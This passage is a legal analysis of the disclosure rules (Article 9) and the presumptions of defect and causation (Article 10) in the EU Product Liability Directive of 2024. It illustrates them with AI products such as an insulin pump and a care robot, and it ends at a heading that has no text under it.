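# Disclosure of evidence and presumptions of defect and causation in the EU Product Liability Directive of 2024

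## What the directive covers and why proof is difficult

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) governs who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. Under Article 9, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Under Article 10, a court must in certain situations presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, unless the defendant disproves it. The directive replaces one from 1985, and each member state must write its rules into national law.

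### Liability without fault

Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer owes compensation if a defect in its product caused damage, however careful the company was. The claimant (the person asking the court for compensation) therefore does not have to prove carelessness, which an ordinary negligence case would require. Article 10(1) still requires the claimant to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

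Under this burden of proof, the claimant loses if any of the three remains in doubt at the end of the case. National law sets the standard of proof, which is how sure a court must be before it treats a fact as proved. According to recital 48, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles and guide their interpretation, that standard often requires "a high degree of probability".

Damage is usually easier to prove than defectiveness. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than EU or national law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, regardless of the particular user's expectations. It looks at the design, the instructions, the safety rules for that kind of product, and foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Warnings do not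 prevent an otherwise unsafe product from being defective. The court also considers whether the product can continue to learn after it reaches the market. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability in some cases, but the manufacturer must prove that an exemption applies. One exemption applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Another applies if the defect probably arose only after the product went on the market, but a manufacturer cannot use it when the defect is due to software within its control or to its failure to supply updates that the product needed to stay safe.

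### Products, defendants and damage

The old directive left it uncertain whether software was a product. Article 4 of the 2024 directive resolves this by defining "product" as every movable thing, as well as electricity, raw materials, design files for 3D printers, and software, including AI systems. Software is covered whether the user installs it, reaches it through the cloud or rents it as a service, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. Digital services can also count as components if the product could not perform one of its functions without them, as with live traffic data in a navigation system.

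Information is not a product, according to recital 13. Article 2 also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the developer charges a price or takes users' personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Posting code on an open repository does not by itself make the activity commercial. If a company builds volunteers' code into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in that code, but the volunteers are not.

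Article 8 gives the claimant a fairly long list of possible defendants:

- the manufacturer, including a company that sells the product under its own brand;
- the manufacturer of a defective component that made the whole product defective;
- for a manufacturer outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if the EU has neither, the firm that stores, packs and ships the goods;
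- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market;
- a distributor, and in some cases an online marketplace, that fails to identify a liable company in the EU or its own supplier within a month of the injured person's request.

When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any one of them. For example, if a company sells a medical app built on another firm's AI model, and a defect in the model makes the app dangerous, a patient harmed as a result can sue both.

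Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally. Only human beings can be the injured party. The 2024 directive removes the 1985 directive's €500 threshold for property damage.

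The directive does not cover many of the harms people fear from AI. According to recital 24, discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss (money lost without any injury or damage to property) do not by themselves trigger liability. A job applicant whom a screening system rejects because of her sex has no claim under the directive, and neither does an investor who loses savings through a faulty trading program. They may have claims under other laws, but the directive's rules on disclosure (Article 9) and presumptions (Article 10) do not apply to those claims.

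### Wrong advice from a chatbot

The exclusion of information has an awkward consequence for chatbots. In the Krone case (C-65/20), an Austrian newspaper had printed inaccurate health advice about the use of a plant, and a reader who followed it was injured. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such an article is not a defective product, so neither the publisher nor the printer was liable without fault (*An article in a printed newspaper that provides inaccurate health advice*, 2021). According to the case note *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered by the Product Liability Directive*, the court reasoned that the 1985 directive covered movable things but not services, and that the advice was "unrelated to the printed newspaper" as an object.

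Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, applied these facts to a chatbot in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), which he wrote as an expert for the German parliament's legal affairs committee. He argues that users whose health suffers because a chatbot gave them grossly wrong medical advice still have no claim under product liability law. He concedes that part of the Krone reasoning has become doubtful, because the new directive covers some services, but he considers recital 13's exclusion of information sufficient to rule out a claim. He also thinks this result is right, because a test of product safety is poorly suited to weighing freedom of information against the protection of personality rights.

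That is his reading of recital 13 and of Krone, but a claimant's lawyer could argue the opposite. The exception for information appears only in a recital, not in Article 4, and a recital creates no rule by itself. The recital's examples are media files, e-books and bare source code, all of which exist before anyone opens them. A chatbot generates its answer when it runs, and the same recital describes software as "capable of causing damage through its execution". The Court of Justice has not yet had to decide the point, because the directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The same doubt does not arise for AI software that steers a vehicle or sets the dose of a drug.

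### Proof under the 1985 directive

Article 4 of the earlier directive, from 1985, also required the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. It did not regulate how to prove them, as the Court of Justice of the European Union noted in *Arrêt de la Cour (deuxième chambre)* (2017). National law determined which evidence was admissible, how much weight it carried and how sure the judge had to be, but those rules could not make compensation practically impossible or excessively difficult to obtain.

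National law also governed access to the manufacturer's information. The European Commission's *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (2018) cites a 2014 judgment in which the Court accepted national rules that let consumers demand information from a manufacturer about a product's adverse effects. The directive did not help claimants in countries without such rules to get this information.

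Two rulings eased the burden of proof. Boston Scientific (C-503/13), from 2015, concerned pacemakers. The manufacturer had told doctors that a sealing component might degrade and that the battery could then run down without warning. Two patients received new devices, and the old ones were destroyed without further examination, so nobody could show that those two had been faulty. *Where a medical device has a potential defect* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015) summarises the ruling, under which a court may classify all products of the same model as defective and the manufacturer must pay for replacement where it is necessary. A court could therefore infer that one device was defective from a potential defect in its series. The Court tied this inference to the "abnormal potential for damage" of such implants (quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft), so it is not obvious that it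 extends to everyday goods. Recital 30 of the new directive contains a narrower version, which covers a product from the same series as one "already proven to be defective".

Sanofi Pasteur (C-621/15) concerned causation as well as defect. A Frenchman, Mr W, received three injections of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. He fell ill that August, and doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis in November 2000. The Paris court of appeal dismissed his claim because there was no scientific consensus linking the vaccine to the disease. It added that his lack of a family history of multiple sclerosis was weak evidence, since 92 to 95% of people with the disease have no such history.

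In 2017, at the request of France's Court of Cassation, the Court of Justice ruled in the case that a judge may find both a defect and a causal link from "serious, specific and consistent" evidence, even when medical research neither confirms nor rules out the link. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Where there is a lack of scientific consensus* (2017) gives examples of evidence that could together be enough: a short interval between vaccination and illness, no personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of similar reported cases. Accepting only proof from medical research would undermine the directive. But the defect must still be the most plausible explanation once the judge has heard the manufacturer's side, and no national legislature or court may rule that certain facts automatically establish the causal link. A member state could therefore allow its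 judges to infer causation but could not oblige them to, and presumptions of the kind now in Article 10 had to come from the EU legislature.

### How often claims failed on proof

The Commission's 2018 evaluation of the old directive drew on an external study that had found 798 product liability claims in national courts from 2000 to 2016. About 60% of them (476) succeeded. Of the 321 rejections, 102 (32%) were for failure to prove the defect and 67 (21%) for failure to prove the causal link. Together, these two reasons account for 53% of the rejections and roughly one in five of all claims.

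The sample is rough because it includes only what a network of lawyers could find in public and commercial databases, with no first-instance decisions from France. Most disputes also seem to end out of court, often confidentially. The sample also omits people who never sued because they expected to fail on proof, which if anything makes the problem look smaller than it was. The European Commission still called the burden of proof the "single most difficult stepping stone" to compensation, although it insisted that the requirement had to stay.

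The figures are almost no guide to software, because the study found only one case that concerned emerging digital technology. In that case, from Bulgaria, the owner of a failed data storage unit sought about €800 for lost files but could not prove that the files had been on the disk before it failed.

### The information gap

Consumer organisations complained during the evaluation that injured people have to pay for evidence in advance and know much less about the product than the producer does. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union took up the complaint in recital 42, which states that claimants are often at a significant disadvantage in accessing and understanding information on how a product was made and how it operates. Even a claimant who obtains the documents may be unable to understand them.

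Machine learning makes it harder both to obtain evidence and to prove a defect from it. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and an expert with the source code can look for the faulty one. In machine learning, a training process adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system performs well on example data, and the system's behaviour depends on all those numbers together. The developer holds the training data and test results, and often the operating logs too, and may have updated the system since it caused the harm. Even full disclosure might not be enough, since there may be no faulty line of code to find, and the developers themselves often cannot explain a particular output.

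A patient whose AI-controlled insulin pump delivers far too large a dose can prove the damage with hospital records. To prove that the pump was defective, she has to show that it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a single bad dose could also result from a user's wrong entry. To prove causation, she may have to trace the dose back through the model to the defect. Recital 48 gives a similar example of complexity, in which the claimant could prove the causal link only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". Disclosure under Article 9 can supply the documents she lacks, and the presumptions in Article 10 are partly for claimants who have received such documents and still cannot prove their case.

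### From proposal to adoption

The Commission proposed the new directive in 2022. Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on a text in December 2023, in three-way talks known as a trilogue. Parliament adopted its position on 12 March 2024, and the Council approved the text on 10 October. Both signed it on 23 October, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 18 November. Wagner calls the adoption astonishingly quick and quiet. He thinks companies that find the new rules burdensome should have objected in Brussels at the time, because national parliaments must now implement the directive and cannot correct it.

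## How a court orders disclosure under Article 9

Under Article 9(1), a defendant must disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has sued, has shown that the claim is plausible and asks for the evidence. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, protects trade secrets, and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

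### The steps of the procedure

An injured person can use Article 9 only after she has sued. The patient with the insulin pump therefore cannot use it to find out whether a lawsuit would be worthwhile. Article 9(7) does, however, preserve any national rules on pre-trial disclosure. Wagner sees little practical need for a right to disclosure before suing. He expects that manufacturers will often show their evidence voluntarily to deter hopeless lawsuits, and he advises claimants who are refused to sue at once and obtain the documents in court. Someone with a modest claim may find that advice hard to follow, because she must risk the cost of a lawsuit before she knows what the documents contain.

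Once in court, the claimant must present "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim for compensation". The directive does not define plausibility. The plausibility threshold must be lower than the standard of proof at the end of the case, since otherwise only claimants who no longer needed the evidence could obtain it. But a bare allegation is not enough, because Article 9(1) requires evidence as well as facts. The pump patient could present hospital records of the overdose, the dose history on the pump's display and any reports she can find of similar accidents.

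National courts may differ in how much they require before they accept a claim as plausible. The German government's draft law equates plausibility with a test that German judges already use, according to DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement by the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of industry and commerce. In that test, the judge asks whether the alleged facts would justify the claim if they were true. On its own, the test would be more lenient than Article 9(1), because the judge does not consider the evidence.

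The defendant has to disclose only relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which clearly includes files on its own servers. Article 9 does not require a company to keep records, so if the pump maker has overwritten the software version that ran on the day of the overdose, the court cannot obtain it from that company. Under recital 42, however, evidence includes new documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. If the pump maker stores error reports in three databases, a court could make it produce a single list of all overdoses on one software version. The recital refers to "available evidence", so this duty probably does not extend to running new experiments.

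Articles 9(3) and 9(4) limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and require the court to consider the legitimate interests of everyone concerned, including third parties. According to recital 42, one aim is to avoid "non-specific searches" for irrelevant information. A demand for every email about the pump would probably fail, but a request for the dose logs from the week of the overdose and test reports on the software version then in use would have a much better chance.

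Finally, under Article 9(6), the court can require evidence to be presented in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner", if the cost and effort are proportionate. It can do so at the opposing party's reasoned request or, where national law allows, on its own initiative. The pump maker might have to convert a log from its own file format to a readable table and explain the error codes. Article 9(6) does not require it to explain why the model set a particular dose.

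### The defendant's right to evidence

Under Article 9(2), a defendant can likewise obtain relevant evidence at the claimant's disposal if it shows, with facts and evidence, that it needs the material to counter the claim. The pump maker might ask for the pump, the patient's phone if she controlled the pump with an app, and medical records that could reveal another cause of her injury. The same limits of necessity and proportionality apply. But the special measures in Article 9(5) cover only trade secrets that a defendant must disclose. The patient therefore has to rely on the general protection of confidential information in Article 9(4) and on national law to keep her medical records private.

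The consequences of a refusal also differ, because the directive contains no presumption against a claimant who withholds evidence. Schmidt-Kessel (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, points out that the German draft has no express sanction for this either. He would have courts fill the gap with two general principles of EU law: national procedure must make EU rights effective and treat them no worse than comparable national rights.

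### Trade secrets and lawyers' advice

A trade secret is secret information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A company cannot refuse to disclose a document just because it contains a trade secret. Under Article 9(4), the court weighs secrecy against other interests, and Article 9(5) would have no purpose if courts could never order a company to disclose a trade secret. The court may still find that disclosure would be disproportionate, for example because a less sensitive document proves the same point.

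Article 9(5) also covers alleged trade secrets, so a court can protect a document before it has decided whether the content really is secret. A party can request protection with reasons, or the court can act on its own initiative. According to recital 45, the available measures should at least allow a court to:

- restrict access to documents that contain trade secrets;
- restrict access to hearings to a limited number of people;
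- release only redacted documents or transcripts.

These measures can continue after the case ends. When choosing among them, the court considers the right to a fair trial and the harm that granting or refusing protection could cause to either party or a third party.

Legal professional privilege protects confidential communication between lawyers and their clients. Recital 42 mentions it alongside trade secrets as confidential information that courts should protect under EU and national law. But privilege normally keeps a document from the other side altogether, whereas the measures in Article 9(5) let the parties use a document while keeping it confidential. If the pump maker asks its lawyers after the accident whether it is liable, national privilege rules will determine whether their answer stays confidential. Those rules probably will not protect an engineer's earlier test report merely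 because the company later sent it to a lawyer. Wagner wants Germany to regulate this protection by statute, as part of a general right to disclosure in its code of civil procedure.

### Which AI records a claimant can reach

Article 9 does not list types of evidence. The recitals mention only one kind of record that AI developers typically keep, logs of a product's operation. The outcomes below are therefore inferences, made by applying the tests of relevance, necessity and proportionality to the pump case.

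| Record | What it could show | Likely outcome (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Dose limits, intended use and known risks | Disclosure of the parts on dosing, with redactions |
| Test results | Whether the failure appeared before sale | Disclosure for the same software version and type of failure |
| Incident reports | Whether other patients received overdoses | Disclosure of similar cases, without patients' names |
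| Operating logs | What the patient entered and what the pump did | Full disclosure for the period around the overdose |
| Training data | Whether the data included patients like her | A description or sample, and rarely the whole dataset |
| Model weights | How the model responds to her readings | Access for an expert under strict secrecy, if other evidence is not enough |

DIHK expects courts to demand design drawings, technical documents and findings from product monitoring. It worries about test results, because a record of a failed or abandoned test could count against a company that did not also record what it changed in response. It therefore expects that companies will need complete documentation from the development phase onwards, at considerable administrative cost. But the same records would help a company that had found and corrected a fault.

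Training data is harder to obtain because of its volume and because it may contain other people's personal data. The directive does not affect EU data protection law, so a court would have to take account of both.

A claimant may need access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that an expert can run the same version of the model on the patient's readings and see whether the overdose recurs. A court could easily conclude that the claimant does not need them, because a file of billions of numbers is unreadable and the weights are valuable trade secrets for many developers. The company could run this test itself, but Article 9 probably does not oblige it to produce new results, which strengthens the claimant's case for access. A court could let the expert test the model on the company's own computers, so that the company does not have to hand over a copy of the weights.

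### When another company has the records

The seller of an AI product often lacks many of these records. If the pump maker licensed its dosing model from another firm, it would have its own tests and perhaps the logs, but the supplier would hold the training data and possibly the weights. Article 9(1) covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the pump maker has a contractual right to demand records from its supplier, a claimant could argue that those records are at the pump maker's disposal, but the directive does not settle the point.

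Her other option is to also sue the supplier as a component manufacturer. Article 8(1)(b) allows this if the model became part of the pump within the pump maker's control. The supplier would then be a defendant, and Article 9(1) would apply directly to its records.

Schmidt-Kessel, a professor of consumer law at the University of Bayreuth, extends this to datasets used to train AI. He argues that they are components under the German draft, which, much like the directive, defines a component as any tangible or intangible item that is part of a product or connected with it. On his reading, the supplier of a defective dataset could also be liable and would have to disclose its records. A supplier could object that the finished product does not normally contain the dataset.

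A claimant who sues the supplier must make it plausible that the model itself was defective before she has seen the supplier's records, and she may have to pay a second opponent's costs if she loses. If the supplier is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative, but these firms may have no technical records. Article 9 does not give her access to the records of volunteers who developed the model as non-commercial open-source software, because they are not liable.

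Public authorities are another possible source of evidence, since manufacturers have to report safety problems to them. Wagner thinks a right to disclosure against product safety authorities would have been an obvious addition, but he doubts that a member state may create one. The directive sets maximum harmonisation, meaning that national law may be neither stricter nor more lenient unless the directive allows it, and Article 9(7) preserves only national rules on pre-trial disclosure. Member states do seem free to create such a right, however, because recital 43 lists disclosure by third parties among the matters that the directive does not regulate.

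### What national law decides

Recital 43 leaves five matters to the member states:

- disclosure before a lawsuit;
- how precisely a party must identify the evidence it wants;
- disclosure by third parties;
- disclosure in declaratory actions, where the claimant asks the court only to declare, for example, that the defendant is liable;
- sanctions for a party that does not comply, such as fines.

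Under Article 10, a product is presumed defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence. This presumption applies in every member state, whatever other sanctions national law provides.

### How the article changed in the negotiations

The Commission's 2022 proposal set out the disclosure rules in Article 8, which had only four paragraphs. That article already contained the plausibility threshold, the limits of necessity and proportionality, and protection for trade secrets. A recital in the proposal included the duty to compile new documents.

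The proposal would have given courts the power to order disclosure. In a draft from the first half of 2023, the Council of the EU (2023) changed the first paragraph to require the defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant had met the conditions, as the final directive does. The change is significant because a court may choose not to use a power, whereas under the final text it has to decide only whether the conditions are met and how far disclosure should go. The Council also specified that the claim must already be before a national court, tied the limits on disclosure to national law, and added the list of unregulated matters that is now recital 43.

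Negotiators later added three paragraphs to the proposed article, covering the defendant's right to evidence, the understandable presentation of evidence, and pre-trial disclosure. They also extended the article's protection of trade secrets to the period after the proceedings, which the proposal had mentioned only in a recital, and added the references to privilege and non-specific searches.

The definition of a component affects whom a claimant can sue and therefore whose records she can obtain. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive*, from October 2023, proposed adding "embedded software" and raw materials to the definition. The final version mentions raw materials but not embedded software, which it still covers as an intangible item.

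### The German objections

DIHK considers the new rules similar to American discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit can demand a wide range of documents from each other before trial. It fears that claimants with little evidence will sue in the hope of finding some, and suspects that competitors could hide behind a claimant to obtain trade secrets.

Article 9 contains several safeguards against this. A claimant needs some evidence before she can demand more, and the court must refuse disclosure that is irrelevant, unnecessary or disproportionate. But the directive does not regulate how precisely she must describe the documents, which weakens these safeguards. DIHK proposes that German law apply its existing requirements for document requests, and recital 43 appears to leave Germany free to do so. The safeguards also do little about another DIHK concern, that the parties will fight long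 side disputes over disclosure, as they do in cartel lawsuits, and the proportionality test gives them more to argue about.

DIHK also sees a conflict with fundamental principles of German civil procedure, which traditionally leaves each party to produce its own evidence. Wagner considers such objections too late in any case, and points out that German law already gives disclosure rights to holders of patents, trade marks and copyrights, victims of cartels, and investors. These precedents make the conflict look less fundamental than DIHK suggests. Wagner calls it absurd to treat these groups' claims as more important than those of people with severe injuries, and wants a right to disclosure in all civil cases.

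DIHK has a stronger complaint about secrecy. Under the German draft, at least one person from each party, along with their lawyers, would see even documents that the court had classified as secret. Anyone who misused them would risk a fine of up to €100,000 or six months' detention, which DIHK considers a weak deterrent because many trade secrets are worth more. It points out that French courts can restrict a secret document to the judge or an expert. Austrian courts can restrict it to a court-appointed expert, and DIHK wants Germany to adopt a similar rule, under which the expert would also write a summary without the secrets.

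Wagner agrees that Germany urgently needs such an in camera procedure. In the strict form he has in mind, the court and neutral persons such as experts would see the confidential evidence, but the opposing party, and possibly its lawyers, would not. The EU's trade secrets directive guarantees access for at least one person from each party and their lawyers, but he argues that this guarantee applies only to lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets. German legislators could therefore create a stricter procedure for product liability, although he did not expect them to do so in this law.

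DIHK goes further and argues that EU case law presupposes an in camera procedure. It cites a 2025 judgment (C-203/22) on a person's right of access to their own data, in which the Court of Justice required the data holder to submit information containing trade secrets to the competent court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judgment is weaker support than DIHK suggests, because reading a document to decide whether a person may see it is different from deciding that person's claim on evidence they have never seen. Recital 45, which DIHK also cites, refers to access for "a limited number of people" and does not mention excluding the opposing party.

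Wagner concedes that his procedure would curtail the claimant's right to be heard, which includes the right to know the evidence and respond to it. He considers this acceptable because the procedure helps her enforce her own claim and protects the defendant's legitimate interest in secrecy. The procedure could still seriously weaken her case. Suppose the pump's log records that the patient entered the excessive dose herself. She may be the only person who knows that she was asleep at the time, but she cannot tell the court that the entry is false if she never learns of it. Her lawyer could not question the expert's reading of the log either, while the manufacturer, which knows what the log contains, could comment on all of it.

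The claimant would lose less by being denied access to model weights, since she could not read them anyway and a neutral expert could run tests that her lawyer proposes. A court with both options could reserve the strict procedure for weights and source code, and let the claimant, her lawyer and her own expert see logs and incident reports under a duty of confidentiality.

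## How Article 10 presumes defectiveness and causation

Article 10 contains five presumptions. All are rebuttable, which means that the defendant can disprove the presumed fact.

| Provision | Condition | What the court presumes | How the defendant can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9(1) | Defectiveness | Show that it had nothing more to disclose, or prove that the product was safe |
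| 10(2)(b) | The claimant proves a breach of a mandatory safety requirement that protects against the risk of this damage | Defectiveness | Show compliance, or that the rule protects against another risk, or (disputed) that the product was safe anyway |
| 10(2)(c) | The claimant proves that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defectiveness | Show unforeseeable use, or prove that something other than a defect caused the malfunction |
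| 10(3) | The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Causal link | Prove another cause |
| 10(4) | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely | Defectiveness, causal link or both | Contest the difficulties or the likelihood, or prove the opposite |

If the judge is still unsure about a presumed fact at the end of the case, the defendant loses on that point (Rimkutė, 2025, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*). The defendant can still rely on the exemptions in Article 11.

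An invented case shows how the routes differ. A home care robot lifts a man with weak legs out of bed every morning. Its control system learned from recorded lifts how to move the arms. One morning an arm lets go, and he falls and breaks his hip. He thinks the robot released him too early, but the manufacturer thinks he twisted out of its grip. The robot reached the market on 9 December 2026, the first day the directive covers. A May 2026 correction, included in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), made the start date one day earlier.

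### Failure to disclose evidence

The man asks for the robot's logs from that morning and for tests of its control software. If the manufacturer withholds any of this evidence that it has to disclose, the court must presume that the robot was defective. According to recital 46, this presumption is meant to give defendants an incentive to comply with their duty to disclose.

The claimant still has to prove the causal link. Schmidt-Kessel notes that the German draft does not expressly presume causation when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence, but thinks that the draft's version of Article 10(4) would help the claimant. The manufacturer could object that Article 10(4) applies only "despite the disclosure of evidence", and that it disclosed nothing. Courts have good reason to reject this objection, because accepting it would let the manufacturer benefit from its own refusal.

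Article 10(2)(a) does not distinguish between withholding everything and withholding a single file, so, read literally, it applies the presumption to any gap in the relevant evidence. But the duty to disclose covers only what is necessary and proportionate, so a court could disregard a trivial gap. The presumption should still apply if the manufacturer hands over the whole morning's log except for the three seconds before the fall.

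A manufacturer whose server routinely overwrote the log before the lawsuit has probably not failed to disclose it, because the manufacturer no longer has it. On this reading, however, a company could also escape the presumption by deleting the log after it heard of the accident. The directive has no rule against this, so courts would have to use national rules on destroyed evidence or the principle that national procedure must make EU rights effective. The directive also does not settle who must prove that the log no longer exists.

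### Breach of a safety requirement

Suppose a mandatory rule requires lifting robots to keep hold of a person when a sensor fails, and an expert shows that this robot does not. The man can then rely on the presumption in Article 10(2)(b), because the rule protects against falls. A breach of a rule on battery fires would not let him do so. Under recital 34, the court can consider a recall, but a recall does not by itself create a presumption.

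Wagner points out that Articles 7(1) and 10(2)(b) contradict each other. Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, whereas under Article 10(2)(b), the court merely presumes a defect when the product breaches a safety requirement. He thinks it would be risky for the German legislature to choose one reading, and that the Court of Justice will have to decide.

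The manufacturer might argue that the robot was safe despite the breach, for example because a mechanical lock did the same job as the required function. This argument could succeed if the breach only creates a presumption of defectiveness, but it is irrelevant if the breach is itself a defect. Schmidt-Kessel expects the breach itself to count as a defect, so he thinks the right of rebuttal will hardly help manufacturers that breach safety law.

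One way to reconcile Articles 7 and 10 is to look at what the breached rule requires. A robot without a required safety function lacks the safety that the law requires, so Article 7 applies directly. A robot that breaches a documentation rule may still be as safe as the law requires, so a rebuttable presumption makes sense. The legal guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) goes further, arguing that breaches of purely formal requirements will typically not be enough to establish a defect that leads to liability.

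### Missing logs

Under Recital 46, the presumption of defectiveness also applies when EU or national law requires a product to have the means to log information about its operation and the product lacks them. This breach is especially relevant to AI. The man would not have to prove what the log would have shown. The manufacturer could try to prove by other means that the robot was safe, but it would lack the best evidence.

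The recital concerns products that cannot record the required information. If the robot recorded the information but the company later lost the file, the man would have to rely on Article 10(2)(a), with the difficulties described above. A manufacturer might also object that a log records accidents rather than preventing them, so a logging rule does not protect "against the risk of the damage", as Article 10(2)(b) requires. The recital weighs against this objection, and logs can prevent later accidents by revealing a dangerous pattern. But the objection could still succeed, because a recital cannot override an article.

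Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, the obvious source of a logging duty, does not apply yet. It will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The act's duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists and in August 2027 for AI that is a safety component of regulated products such as machinery, but an omnibus law postponed them in 2026. So a care robot sold in December 2026 without a logging function does not breach Article 12, and the man would have to find another EU or national rule that requires logging.

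### Obvious malfunction

Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes during foreseeable use. Rimkutė compares the presumption to the legal doctrine that some accidents speak for themselves, since bottles do not ordinarily explode without a defect. Her AI example is a cleaning robot that suddenly accelerates during normal operation and injures its user. The court may presume that the robot is defective even if nobody has found the error in its control software.

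If the care robot had swung its arm across the room while nobody was using it, the man could easily rely on this presumption. An arm that opens half a second early is a less obvious malfunction, because he might have twisted free. Learned control systems can often fail this way, making a smooth movement that is wrong for the situation. The man must also prove that the malfunction caused his injury, which leaves little to dispute about the causal link once he succeeds.

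The presumption broadened during the negotiations. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) covered malfunctions during "normal use", while the final text covers "reasonably foreseeable use". Even if the man was holding a cup of coffee during the lift, contrary to the instructions, that alone probably would not allow the manufacturer to defeat the presumption.

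### Damage typical of the defect

Suppose instead that the man proves that the robot's grip sensor wears out too early. A fall is typical of a failing grip, so under Article 10(3) the court presumes that the defect caused it. The manufacturer would then have to prove another cause, perhaps with a log that records full grip force until the man twisted free. The presumption would not apply if he had suffered a burn, because a failing grip does not typically cause burns.

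Under recital 47, courts should judge what is typical primarily from similar cases. There may be no similar cases for a new kind of AI product, although experience with older lifting machines could help. Schmidt-Kessel agrees with Wagner that the rule paraphrases a form of prima facie proof in German law, in which judges infer a cause from the typical course of events.

Article 10(3) applies where "it has been established" that the product is defective, but it is unclear whether a presumed defect is enough. A claimant can argue that the purpose of a presumption is to establish a fact without full proof. This argument works well if the court presumed the defect because of a particular breach or malfunction, but badly after a refusal to disclose, because the court then presumes that the product was defective without knowing what was wrong with it, and cannot easily say which injuries are typical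 of "the defect in question". The court could assume the defect that the claimant alleges, but nothing in Article 10 requires it to.

### Excessive difficulties

Article 10(4) applies only if the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving defectiveness or causation after disclosure, and shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *Providing a Fairer and More Effective Apportionment of Risk* (2025), a paper from a business lobby, presents these two conditions as alternatives, but the directive joins them with "and".

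Recital 48 makes the condition of excessive difficulties fairly easy to meet. The claimant should argue that the difficulties exist but does not have to prove them. The court considers the complexity of the product, technology, data and causal link, and the recital names machine learning as an example of complex technology. In a case about an AI system, the claimant does not have to explain the system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove.

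The man could therefore argue that a learned system controls the arms, that the disclosed log consists of thousands of joint commands, and that his expert cannot tell from it why the arm opened. He does not have to explain how the neural network works. The manufacturer can reply that proof is not excessively difficult, for instance by producing a readable replay of the lift that shows the cause. If the arm opened because a bolt broke, AI elsewhere in the robot would not make the case complex.

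He must also show that a defect is likely, using evidence such as reports of similar falls or a log entry that records the grip loosening before he moved. As Rimkutė notes, he can succeed without identifying the precise flaw in the algorithm.

The 2022 proposal was stricter. The claimant would have had to demonstrate, with "sufficiently relevant evidence", that the product contributed to the damage, as well as showing that a defect or its causal role was likely. The final text drops both the need to demonstrate contribution and the "sufficiently relevant evidence" standard. This makes little difference in the robot case, where the man was in the robot's arms. It matters more for a patient who falls ill after taking a medicine and cannot prove that the medicine played any part. Recital 48 gives the link between a medicine and a health condition as an example of complexity, and the proposal's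 contribution requirement could have excluded many such patients. The manufacturer still has some protection, because the patient must show that causation is likely before the court can presume it.

Negotiators added "in particular" before "due to technical or scientific complexity", so other kinds of difficulty may count. For example, a claimant might argue that an expert analysis costs far more than the claim is worth, although it is uncertain whether courts will accept that. Negotiators also moved the defendant's express right to contest the difficulties and the likelihood from the article to recital 48.

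### What "likely" means

Suppose, for illustration, that a national court must be 90% sure of a fact before treating it as proved. After hearing all the evidence, it considers a defect 60% likely. It would ordinarily reject the claim, but under Article 10(4) it would presume the defect if "likely" means more than 50%.

The directive does not define "likely". According to Schmidt-Kessel, Wagner reads it as a probability of more than 50%, at least for causation. The law firm Freshfields calls it "a lower standard than probability", which suggests that less might be enough. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform wants member states to define it as more than merely possible.

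The history of the text supports a higher threshold than possibility. In October 2023, a joint industry letter, EuroCommerce's *Product Liability Directive* (2023), complained that Parliament had added the "possibility" of a defect to this paragraph, and the final version does not contain the word. "Likely" also most naturally means a probability of more than 50%. This reading fits recital 48, which contrasts "likely" with the stricter standard that national law often requires.

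On that reading, the presumption would help claimants much more in some countries than in others. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant who shows that a defect is 60% likely has proved it without the presumption. In a country with a more demanding standard of proof, a claimant with the same evidence would win only because of Article 10(4).

### Presuming both the defect and the causal link

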